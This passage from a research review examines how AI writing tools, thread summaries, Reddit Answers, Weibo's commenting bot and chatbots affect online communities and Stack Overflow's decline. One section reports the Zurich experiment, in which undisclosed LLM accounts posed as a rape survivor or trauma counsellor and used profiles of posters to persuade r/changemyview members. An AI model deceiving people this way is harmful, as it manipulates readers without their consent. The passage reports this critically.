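where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between groups. If a test treats everyone as independent, its standard errors should grow by the square root of the design effect. With groups of five and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the standard errors should be about 18% larger. Møller and colleagues randomised whole groups but describe tests on individuals, with no such correction.

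This matters more for some results than for others. The drop of 0.29 points with Conversation Starter has a standard error of 0.10 and would stay significant at the 5% level unless *ρ* were above about 0.29. The drop of 0.18 with Chat is not significant at that level even without a correction. The rise in suspicion is so large that a correction would hardly put it in doubt. With four tools and six main outcomes, the researchers also made at least 24 comparisons with the control groups. If no tool had any effect, about one of these would still be significant at the 5% level, so a single weak result deserves little trust.

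### Titles for a million uploaders

A much larger experiment does measure how much people contribute, though it tested AI help with video titles, a much shorter kind of writing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, studied an Asian short-video platform with over 300 million daily users. In the summer of 2023, the platform randomly gave some uploaders an AI-written title for each new video. The model generated the title from several frames of the video and any text in them, and filled it in on the posting page, where uploaders could keep, edit or delete it. The other uploaders had to write their own title or leave the box empty. The researchers followed about two million uploaders, half of them with the tool, and over ten million videos.

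People with the tool did not post more videos. This comparison covers only people who posted at least once during the two weeks, so it would miss anyone the tool had persuaded to start posting. But the number of people who posted was similar in both groups, at 1,024,940 with the tool and 1,023,093 without it. If the platform split its users evenly, the difference is under 0.2% and well within what chance would produce. However, a title is a small part of the work of making a video, and a tool that writes a whole comment removes far more of the effort.

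The tool raised the share of videos with a title from 59% to about 83%. For uploaders who had it, the number of views that lasted past the platform's minimum rose by 1.6%, and total watching time rose by 0.9%. Few viewers would have noticed the titles, which appeared in small type at the bottom left of the screen, but the platform's recommendation system uses them to choose whom to show a video to. Zhang and colleagues found that the system predicted viewers' behaviour better for videos from uploaders with the tool. Given one video that a viewer liked and one that they did not, it ranked the liked one higher 92% of the time for these videos and 89% of the time for the others. These figures measure how accurately the system predicted viewers' responses, although CUHK Business School's *While AI whispers, content creators make magic*, an article from the university of one of the researchers,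 describes the result as a rise in likes, shares and follows. Zhang and colleagues did count likes in a separate check, and the results agreed with the rise in views.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that videos gained 7.1% in views when the uploader kept the AI title unchanged. They based the estimate on the random assignment of the tool, because uploaders who kept the title may differ in many ways from those who didn't. Uploaders kept the title unchanged for about 23% of the videos in the group with the tool, so if the overall gain of 1.6% came entirely from those videos, their gain must have been about 1.6 / 0.23, or 7%. This calculation assumes that the tool made no difference to anyone who edited the title or wrote a new one, but the researchers' results suggest that it gave those people ideas.

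The study's most striking result is that, among videos with titles, those from uploaders with the tool got 37.9% fewer views than similar videos from uploaders without it. The researchers take this as a sign that people write better titles than AI does. They may be right, but the size of the loss is hard to believe. The comparison is no longer random, because the tool changed which videos had titles. After the researchers excluded videos that for technical reasons had not received an AI title, about 2.1 million titled videos remained in the group with the tool. The tool had produced more than a million titles for videos that would otherwise have had none, so more than half of the remaining videos probably came from people who would not have bothered to write a title, unlike the people in the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues matched the videos on characteristics such as the uploader's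 number of followers, but matching cannot account for how much effort someone put into a particular video.

A comparison that keeps the random assignment gives better evidence that AI titles can do harm. The tool reduced views by 1.4% for news and instructional videos, whose uploaders more often write a title themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also found that uploaders who heavily rewrote the AI title got 16.5% more views than similar uploaders without the tool. In their example, the AI title was "Enjoy the Beauty of Nature #ScenicNature", and the uploader's version named the mountains and streams in the video. Several uploaders told the researchers that the AI titles gave them ideas when they had none. Here too, people who rewrite a title probably take more care over the rest of the video, so the AI may not account for all of the 16.5%.

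The two experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI help does least harm when people still do the writing. The results for the Feedback tool fit that idea. Participants who had it did not rate the discussion clearly lower, and they felt that they shared values with 43% of their group, compared with 34% in the groups without AI. But the Suggestions tool did more of the writing than any other, and readers rated its replies as highly as those in groups without AI.

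### Who gains and who pays

In Møller and colleagues' experiment, people liked having the AI tools more than they liked reading the resulting comments. Chat was the tool people most wanted to use on social media, but groups that had it rated the comments lower than groups with no AI did. No tool clearly benefited both writers and readers. Suggestions came closest. Its groups had longer comments, more "Love" reactions and no drop in ratings, but they also had more dislikes and the highest level of suspicion.

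Shahbazi and Johnsson report a similar trade-off in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Content Quality in Social Media* (*Electronics*, 2026). They ran experiments on people and analyzed a large collection of social media posts. LLM-assisted posts drew more likes, shares and comments in the short term, but tended to have less informational depth and seem less authentic. The researchers worry about a feedback loop in which people see such posts do well and use AI more often. They leave open whether this happens at scale or lasts.

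Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn data are consistent with the first half of that loop. Among people who posted regularly, those whose use of AI rose got 5.6% more engagement per post and 7.9% more comments in the second half of the period. Those whose use fell got 6.4% less engagement and 10.7% fewer comments. This does not prove that AI caused the gain, because people who care more about their audience for a few months may both use more AI and do other things that attract readers. But the data give no sign that LinkedIn readers engaged less with undisclosed AI writing.

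Engagement can rise without readers getting anything from it. Wu and colleagues quote a post that tells readers to comment the word "TRUST" to receive the secret of making money on LinkedIn. A hundred such replies would count as a hundred comments, but readers would learn nothing from them. Posts with a request for comments got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, but only 8% more reactions. Such requests were slightly more common in AI-assisted posts.

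Length may also have different effects in different places. On LinkedIn, a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement, and length accounted for most of the association between AI and engagement. In Møller and colleagues' groups, longer comments were associated with lower ratings in two of the four conditions. LinkedIn readers who find a long post tedious can scroll past it, so they barely affect the engagement count. Five people with ten minutes to talk have to read one another's comments or ignore one another. A small forum where regulars read everything is more like these groups, because a padded comment may save its writer time but takes more of everyone else's.

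A newer model would probably fix some of what people complained about in 2025. GPT-4o was given the current discussion but none of a member's earlier writing, so it had little chance of sounding like them, and participants asked for a tool that would adapt to their style. A current model with access to a member's old posts could come much closer, which might reduce the dislikes and the complaints about generic text. It would not necessarily shorten the comments, and it might do little about suspicion. Participants with Feedback suspected 39% of their group even though those people had written their own drafts, and members would still know the tool was available if the model improved.

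## What happens when AI itself joins the discussion?

In Møller and colleagues' experiment, members using the writing tools still decided what to post. Platforms and outsiders also put AI text directly into discussions, as a summary above the comments, a bot's reply under a post, or comments from an account that looks like a member's. In experiments, summaries improved people's comments but reduced engagement with the thread, whereas on one Chinese platform a bot's comment led to more human replies.

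### Summaries above the thread

*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They tested AI summaries in simulated social media discussions where participants could comment. The summaries improved the quality of participants' comments without systematically increasing toxicity or negative emotion, but participants engaged less with the threads.

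The comments also moved closer in meaning to the summary, beyond the resemblance expected from their shared topic. Researchers usually measure this by using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then comparing the lists. Heseltine and colleagues call the summaries "informational anchors" that shape the discussion. Anchoring may also explain part of the gain in quality, since a comment that borrows the summary's main arguments is likely to look better informed.

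A summary could raise quality while lowering engagement in two ways. People who only want to know what others think can read the summary and leave. The summary can also help those who stay write better comments, because they already know the main arguments and can respond to them.

The other possible explanation is that the summary changes who comments. Suppose that without a summary, ten people comment on a thread. Four have skimmed it and write comments rated 2 out of 5, and six have read it closely and write comments rated 4, so the average is 3.2. If the summary satisfies the four skimmers and they leave, the average rises to 4, although nobody has written a better comment. Random assignment does not rule this out, because the quality comparison includes only people who commented. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking every participant to write a comment. Readers get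 a better thread either way, but under the second explanation the community has lost its casual commenters.

The form of the summary also affects readers. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 participants simulated threads with either a written summary of the arguments or the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made participants conform more to the majority. The written summaries made polarised threads look balanced, perhaps because "some people say this, others say that" reads the same whether the split is 50–50 or 90–10.

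Platforms also control the instructions used to generate such text. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) tested "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses its chatbot, Grok. They found a slant in its explanations of posts about abortion and traced it to a single instruction from the platform. If people's comments drift towards the text shown beside a thread, such an instruction could affect what members write as well as what they read.

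### What Reddit's AI search picks out

In December 2024, Reddit introduced Reddit Answers, a site-wide summariser, as a faster way to find "human perspectives". It takes a question, retrieves posts and comments from many subreddits, and combines them into one answer with quotations and links.

Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions. They took real posts from 20 advice and support subreddits, had an LLM shorten each one to a search query, and submitted every query three times, about five hours apart. They also collected the threads that Reddit Answers retrieved, which contained 14.68 million comments, to compare the comments it used with those it left out.

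Reddit Answers mostly used comments that were already prominent. The typical comment it chose had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it didn't choose. About 92% of the chosen comments replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. The chosen comments were typically written 1.2 hours after the post, and the rest 5.9 hours after. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of the chosen ones.

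Wording also mattered. Within a thread, a comment that was one standard deviation more formal than another had 49% higher odds of selection. A comment whose use of personal experience was one standard deviation greater had 21% lower odds. Goyal and colleagues attributed 37% of that disadvantage to low scores and poor positions, but the rest remained among comments with similar scores and positions.

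Reddit Answers then rewrote much of the personal material that it kept. "I", "me" and similar words made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06% of the words in the answers. A comment such as "I took this for two weeks and couldn't sleep" might become "some users report trouble sleeping", which doesn't show how many people said it. When two general-purpose models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, answered a sample of the same questions, they also used far fewer of these words than the Reddit comments did, though the gap was smaller than with Reddit Answers.

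The preference for popular comments may be reasonable. Members may vote for a comment because it answers the question well, and a hurried reader would probably read the same top comments. Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with only direct replies to the original post, and estimated how strong an unmeasured factor such as relevance would have to be to explain the results. The main findings held. But people who read only the AI answer will rarely learn that someone disagreed, which they could find out by scrolling down the thread. The audit did not test how the answers affect readers.

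Small communities may have the most to lose from AI answers. When a question came from one of the ten smaller subreddits, about two-thirds of the posts that Reddit Answers retrieved came from larger ones. Two runs of the same question also retrieved identical posts less often for the small subreddits (25% of the time) than for the large ones (42%). When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost identical, so the variation comes mainly from the search rather than the writing.

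The audit and the experiments on summaries suggest a possible loop in which an early, formal comment collects votes, the AI text repeats it, and later commenters echo the AI text. No study has yet followed that loop from start to finish. Reddit Answers is also a search tool, not a summary above the comment box, so its users may never post in the threads it quotes.

### A bot that comments

The best evidence on commenting bots comes from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Weibo runs an account called CommentRobot, which uses an LLM to write comments, and users can request one by tagging it in a post. The bot cannot keep up with demand and answers only about 40% of requests. *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* (Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov, 2025) could therefore compare posts that received a requested comment with posts that did not.

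*Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a summary from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, describes an analysis of over 106,000 posts by 64,000 users in January 2024. Posts with a bot comment received 23% more comments and 11% more likes.

The bot did not choose posts at random, which makes the comparison less reliable. For example, it favoured less active users and answered people who asked for a comment more often than people who asked it a question. The researchers adjusted for differences between authors and posts. To check whether the bot was being drawn to posts that were already popular, they also looked only at posts where it had commented first, and the result barely changed.

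They then tried to isolate the part of the bot's behaviour that was due to chance. When many other people tag the bot within the same minute, it is less likely to reach a given post, for reasons unrelated to that post. Economists call such a source of chance variation an instrument. This analysis also found that bot comments increased replies, but the estimated increase was more than tenfold, which is hard to believe for one short comment. The number of competing requests only slightly changed the odds of an answer, and such a weak instrument can turn small biases into large ones. The analysis therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

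A randomised experiment with 348 active Weibo users avoids this problem. Participants saw posts with no comment, a human comment or a bot comment, and rated how likely they were to like or comment on them. Gies College of Business' *Platforms launch chatbots to help users 'socialize', but do they work?* (2025), an article from Gao's university, reports that both kinds of comment raised engagement, with no significant difference between them. This does not show that the two were equally good, because an experiment with about 116 people per group could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Participants also reported only what they would do, and saying you would reply takes less effort than replying.

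Lysyakov told INFORMS that people who joined in often engaged with other humans rather than with the bot's comment. One reason may be that people find it awkward to be the first to comment on a post. A relevant comment from anyone, including a bot, shows that the post deserves a response and gives people something to agree with or question. Some participants in the experiment gave reasons like this, such as wanting to ask the author whether the bot's breakfast suggestion was any good. Another reason is that the bot did not answer replies to its comments until March 2024, so anyone who wanted a conversation had to have it with a person.

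*Does Social Bot Help Socialize?* finds that people who received a comment from the bot went on to write more posts involving it, but did not post more overall. Gao recommends that Weibo send the bot to active users, whose posts gained more from it. This would probably increase total engagement, but it would also give more attention to people who already have plenty and make the bot even less likely to reply to newcomers whose posts nobody answers.

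These results come from people who had asked for the bot, and they may not apply where a bot joins uninvited. But asking for one has become common. In a working paper described by the news site Indicator, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts on X that tagged Grok to request a fact check between March and September 2025. When they included other wordings and a second AI tool, Perplexity, their estimate rose to almost 1.4 million requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots.

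A bot that praises users seems to have less effect than one that contributes to a discussion. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave relatively inexperienced Reddit users awards, which are small badges. Each award came with a short message from either an account openly identified as a bot or one that looked human. Some messages praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, and others said the user had won a lottery. The sample of 2,442 users included a group that received nothing.

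None of the awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. Those who won a bot's lottery posted less than the group without awards, though this may be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for that. The clearest difference was that Reddit users were more likely to write back to an account that seemed human, so they evidently care whether there is a person on the other side, at least when deciding whether to say thank you.

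### Accounts that pretend to be members

The best-known test of undisclosed AI accounts took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments from accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary members. A researcher checked each comment before it went up, but readers did not know that they were in an experiment or that the comments were written by AI.

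The researchers tried three versions. In one, the LLM saw only the post. In another, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second LLM had made from the poster's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. They reported in a draft paper that about 17% of the comments based only on the post earned a delta, as did 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those from the model trained on winning comments, compared with about 3% of human comments. They also reported that nobody in the subreddit had voiced suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

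The human figure is an average over everyone who commented, including people who wrote a single line or arrived after the poster had lost interest, so the gap between AI and human comments does not show that LLMs argue three to six times better than people. The AI accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A poster may have changed their mind because of the argument or because they believed that someone with that experience was making it, and the experiment could not separate these effects. The small difference between the plain and personalised comments suggests that the guesses about each poster added little.

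The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in late April 2025. The moderators objected that the subreddit bans undisclosed AI comments, that nobody had consented, and that the accounts had profiled real people and invented traumatic histories to influence them. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, without experimenting on its members. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible.

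The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify the study better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists cannot properly check their figures.

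Oda and colleagues' experiment shows how small the difference between acceptable and unacceptable research can be. They had ethics approval and avoided sensitive topics, but they too used accounts that falsely appeared to belong to ordinary users and did not ask for consent, as they acknowledge. Their accounts only sent awards. They had considered having GPT-4 write public comments as well, but found it extremely difficult to get varied comments that could pass as human. The Zurich team evidently succeeded, using newer models and having a researcher check every comment. Oda and colleagues say that Reddit has since become more aggressive towards such accounts. Six months into their experiment, two of their "human" accounts were under a shadow ban, which hides an account's activity from others without telling its owner.

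### Who knows, and what the AI replaces

| Form of AI | Who knows that it is AI | What it may replace | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary above a thread | Everyone who sees it | Reading the thread | Better comments, less engagement |
| Reddit Answers | The person searching | Reading several threads, or asking a new question | Audit did not test readers |
| CommentRobot on Weibo | Anyone who sees its name | Silence under a post | More comments and likes, no rise in posting overall |
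| Undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview | Only the people running them | Attention to human commenters | More deltas than the average human comment |

The difference between the summary and the Weibo bot probably has much to do with where the AI text appears. The bot comments under a post, often before anyone else, and gives the author and other readers something to discuss. A summary needs an existing discussion, and it gives people much of what they would have gained by reading the thread. They then have less reason to open it, and those who do may find their point already in the summary.

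The drop in engagement may therefore not be a loss for every reader. Someone who wants a quick answer about a faulty router is better off with a good summary than with eighty comments. The people who lose out are those who wrote the comments hoping for a reply, and anyone who came for the company. A site could try to serve both groups by placing the summary after the first few comments, or by ending it with a question the thread has left open, though Heseltine and colleagues' results do not show whether either would work.

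Readers in the Zurich experiment could not allow for the AI because they did not know it was there. Someone who spent an evening answering a supposed trauma counsellor could have spent it answering a real member instead, and the researchers' comparison of deltas does not measure that lost time. It also does not measure how persuasive the same comments would have been if they had been labelled as AI. A poster who knew that there was no survivor behind the story could still have considered the argument, but might have given it less weight.

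## Do communities lose members to chatbots, and does that change what remains?

Programmers posted 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026. Reddit's advice communities show no such collapse, so the loss seems to depend on what people go to a community for.

A chatbot substitutes for a community when someone asks it a question that they would otherwise have posted. The lost posts can outnumber those that AI writing tools encourage. Suppose 100 people have a programming problem, and before chatbots, 40 of them would have posted it on a forum. Now 80 get a working answer from a chatbot and never visit the forum. AI writing tools make posting so easy that 14 of the other 20 write a post. People who still need the forum are more willing to post (70% against 40%), but it receives 14 questions instead of 40. Experiments like the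 one by Møller and colleagues cannot detect this loss, because everyone in them has already joined the discussion.

### The early estimates

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The others were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, many of whose users live where OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT.

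Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer questions and answers combined than predicted from the comparison sites, and by late April 2023 the gap had grown to about 25%. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The researchers also checked whether Stack Overflow was losing only posts of little value. The share of posts with more downvotes than upvotes five weeks after they appeared stayed about the same. The researchers also cite an estimate that duplicate questions, which a chatbot might usefully answer instead, make up only about 3% of posts.

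As Ibrahim and Zaki point out, Stack Overflow was the only site in this comparison strongly exposed to ChatGPT, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that happened to Stack Overflow alone in those months. But some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too, which would make the estimate too low. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend the comparison past May 2023, because LLMs had since improved at mathematics and become available in Russia and China.

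Differences between programming languages are better evidence that chatbots were responsible. Stack Overflow posts fell most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which have the most examples in LLM training data. A general dislike of the site would not obviously produce that pattern, though users of popular languages may also have been quicker to try new tools.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with its activity in earlier years. They found that posting fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, but found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, even though chatbots can also answer the programming questions people ask there.

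### From 200,000 questions a month to under 1,000

Whether the early decline was 15% or 25% matters less now that the number of questions has fallen much further. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, gives monthly question counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
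| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true decline is probably somewhat steeper.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release. Many users blame the site's treatment of beginners, whose questions moderators often closed quickly as duplicates or unsuitable. From about 2020, programmers also moved to groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* A site that bans duplicates should also need fewer new questions as its archive grows.

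But the earlier decline was much slower. A fall of 47% over eight years and eight months is about 7% a year, and at that rate Stack Overflow would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. Posts of all kinds fell faster from 2016 to 2022, by about 10% a year, but even at that rate the site would have received about 74,000 questions.

Chatbots may not have answered all of the missing questions. When some people stop asking, those who enjoy answering have fewer questions to answer and fewer readers. Some of them leave, the remaining questions go unanswered for longer, and more people try a chatbot instead. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found early signs of this. Among experienced users, answers fell more than questions did. A community that had already annoyed many of its members was probably more vulnerable to this cycle, which may be why the old problems and the new technology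 did more damage together than either would have alone.

Stack Overflow says that counting questions is a poor way to judge it. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that 64% of respondents to its 2026 developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers on the site. The survey had 30,903 responses, but people who have stopped using Stack Overflow are less likely to have taken part. If people only read old answers and don't add new ones, the site can remain useful for years, but its answers will go out of date.

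### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The company is right that the remaining questions are harder on average. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied Python questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. They had an LLM sort 54,600 of them into basic, intermediate and advanced, after checking its ratings against questions that four people had all rated the same way. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

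These are shares of a shrinking total. For every 1,000 questions Stack Overflow received in November 2022, it received about 38 in December 2025, a drop of about 96%. If Python questions fell at the same rate, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

| Difficulty | Before ChatGPT, per 1,000 questions | Share three years later | Number left three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 330 | 7% | 3 |
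| Intermediate | 530 | 35% | 13 |
| Advanced | 150 | 54% | 21 |

(The published shares do not add up to exactly 100%.) People therefore also asked far fewer advanced questions, about 86% fewer on this calculation. In Han and colleagues' own model, the total falls less, to about 80% below the earlier trend across 30 programming languages. With that smaller fall, the number of advanced questions would still have dropped from 150 to about 108.

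The change in difficulty may also be smaller than the LLM's ratings suggest. Han and colleagues also measured the complexity of the code in the questions by counting the points where a program can take different paths. Across 13 languages, this complexity rose by only about 5% relative to the earlier trend. An LLM may rate a long, carefully explained question as advanced even when its code is ordinary, and people can now use AI to write such explanations.

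Han and colleagues also argue that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in subjects on which Stack Overflow already had plenty of material, where an LLM would have learned most. The evidence for this is weaker. The share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags (the labels users attach to questions) and by an extra 0.11 points for rare ones. Only the fall for common tags was statistically significant, but the two figures are nearly the same, and rare tags had so few questions that a real fall would be hard to detect.

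Neha Sharma of Wharton and Simin Li of Tulane University studied whether the questions were new rather than whether they were hard. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they analyzed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

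Those percentages imply that people had been asking about 43,000 novel questions and 80,000 familiar ones a month. Most of the rise in the novel share therefore came from the loss of familiar questions. The increase in novel questions cannot have lasted, since the whole site now receives fewer than 1,000 questions a month. The measure also overstates novelty, because a simple question counts as novel if it combines two old tools that nobody had tagged together before.

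### Who still asks and who still answers

Researchers disagree about whether newcomers or experts left first. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that Burtch, Lee and Chen found the decline was mostly among newer users, which raised the average expertise of those who stayed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Relative to the comparison sites, first-time posters wrote only 8% fewer posts, while people with 1 to 100 earlier posts wrote about 22% fewer and experts with more than 100 wrote 15% fewer.

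The choice of comparison may explain part of this. If first-time posters became rarer on all the sites, the comparison between sites by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues would remove most of that decline, while a comparison with Stack Overflow's own past would include all of it. The labels also differ, since a "newer" user may already have posted several times.

Later evidence suggests that experts were leaving as well. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Stack Overflow users earn reputation mainly when others upvote their posts, so these were people whose answers readers had valued.

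In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) separated people who mostly asked questions from people who mostly answered them. They took everyone who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for a year afterwards. Askers' posts were at least 80% questions, and answerers' posts were at least 80% answers. Each group was only 1% to 2% of users, because about 95% had posted too little to classify.

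The askers posted fewer questions but, on average, more answers. Their answers also became slightly more similar to what GPT-3.5 wrote for the same questions, which suggests that some of them were using AI even though Stack Overflow had banned AI-written answers within a week of ChatGPT's release. The share of askers' answers that the original poster accepted dropped by 2 percentage points at ChatGPT's release and kept falling. The answerers wrote fewer answers, but their acceptance rate rose by about 2 points.

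Kim and colleagues' breakdown shows that few askers began answering questions after ChatGPT's release. While 611 started, 4,506 stopped, and 2,802 kept writing about as many answers as before. The number of askers who answered anything fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. The average number of answers per person answering rose largely because the people who stopped had written fewer answers than those who continued. Some of those who stopped would have done so anyway, because people chosen for being active one year are usually less active the next, and the study has no earlier group to compare them with.

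Kim and colleagues also found that 3.3% of answerers' questions had a tag that first appeared after ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.9% of askers' questions. They say that answerers increasingly asked about new topics. But tags that did not exist before the release cannot show whether answerers' interests changed, and answerers may always have been the first to try new tools.

AI can help the members who stay contribute more. In *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* (Alsup, 2025), a University of Florida article, Liangfei Qiu describes research on Stack Overflow in which people who used AI to write answers posted almost 17% more answers a day. Their answers were about 23% shorter and easier to read, but people who relied heavily on AI contributed less. The 17% gain per person is small compared with the loss of nearly all the questions.

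Members of other communities report a similar withdrawal. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11, most of them users of sites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and the Chinese question site Zhihu. Respondents remembered asking, answering and commenting more before they had AI, and commenting had dropped most. Several interviewees said they now ask AI first for facts and go to people for judgement, or to check whether the AI's answer works. One moderator said that AI "makes finding things faster but makes communities quieter". The survey relies on memory and probably missed people who had left, since the researchers recruited partly through the communities.

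### A better average and a smaller archive

What remains of Stack Overflow is better or worse depending on whether one looks at the average question or at everything the community produces. If a basic question is worth one point to the archive, an intermediate one two and an advanced one three, then with the numbers in the table above, the average rises from 1.8 points to 2.5, but the total falls from 1,840 to 92. For the total to hold steady, an average question would have to be worth about 27 times as much as before.

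Difficulty is also a poor guide to usefulness. Thousands of people may look up a basic question, such as how to sort a list, while a hard one about an unusual combination of tools may help three people. A community loses little when people stop asking basic questions that its archive already answers and whose answers chatbots have learned. It loses more when a new tool or version appears, because nobody has written down the simple answers yet.

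A private chat does not replace a public thread, even if it solves the problem. On Stack Overflow, a later visitor could see the date of an answer, the objections to it and perhaps a warning that it no longer worked in the current version. According to KIberblick, the same solution now ends up in one person's chat history. Five colleagues may ask their chatbots the same question and get five slightly different answers. AI coding tools can also learn from a program's documentation and code, but KIberblick considers it an open question whether that will make up for the missing threads.

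Experts who want interesting problems may prefer a site with fewer beginners' questions, but those questions also gave beginners a way into the community. Someone who asks a simple question this year may answer one next year. Han and colleagues worry that this path is disappearing in the most popular subjects. Chatbots may teach beginners just as well, but a person who learns programming from a chatbot has less reason to join a community and help the next beginner.

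### Why Reddit lost less

The most careful evidence on Reddit comes from Ibrahim and Zaki, who compared monthly posts in 26 advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with posts in 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is less of a substitute. They used the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier to account for seasonal changes. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. They calculate that the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

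They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. For advice communities, these estimates averaged close to zero but ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. That spread is wider than their margin of error implies, so the 3.4% limit is probably too tight. Using the spread instead gives a largest plausible fall of about 7%. This is still less than the 8.3% that Gao and Hahn (2025) reported for 17 Reddit advice communities, and far less than the fall on Stack Overflow.

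Posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release relative to the hobby communities. This figure is misleading as a measure of ChatGPT's effect, because the false starts showed that those communities had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years.

Two to three years after the release, the number of posts in the advice communities was 24% higher relative to the hobby communities than in 2021–22. This does not show that chatbots helped them, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries of search results that May, and both may have changed how many people reached Reddit. AI-written posts could also be hiding a fall in human posts, but to hide a fall of 8.3%, the AI-written share would need to have risen about 5 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby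 communities. Ibrahim and Zaki measured a smaller gap, though the uncertainty in the detector scores does not quite rule out 5 points.

Burtch, Lee and Chen attribute Reddit's resilience to social contact. People go there partly for recognition and shared experience, which chatbots provide less well than facts. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may want to hear from people who left theirs. Stack Overflow was built for narrow questions with answers that others can check, and it discouraged conversation, so its members gave up less by asking a chatbot instead. Reddit was also more tolerant of vague questions, which gave people who disliked Stack Overflow's rules an alternative.

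The social explanation fits the difference between the two sites better than it fits the differences within Reddit. If social contact were the main protection, support groups such as r/GriefSupport should have done better than r/techsupport. Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the support groups fell by about 2%, which could be chance. These groups had typically been gaining about 11% a year at the earlier dates, so their growth may have stopped, but the earlier estimates varied too much for Ibrahim and Zaki to tell.

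Other researchers have suggested that people may find it easier to confide in a machine because it does not judge them, in which case the most personal communities would lose members first. Testing this would mean following individual accounts over time to see who stopped posting. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to do this because their sample included groups for grief, abuse and suicidal thoughts, and tracking accounts might have revealed members' identities.

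## Why do readers trust a post less when they suspect AI?

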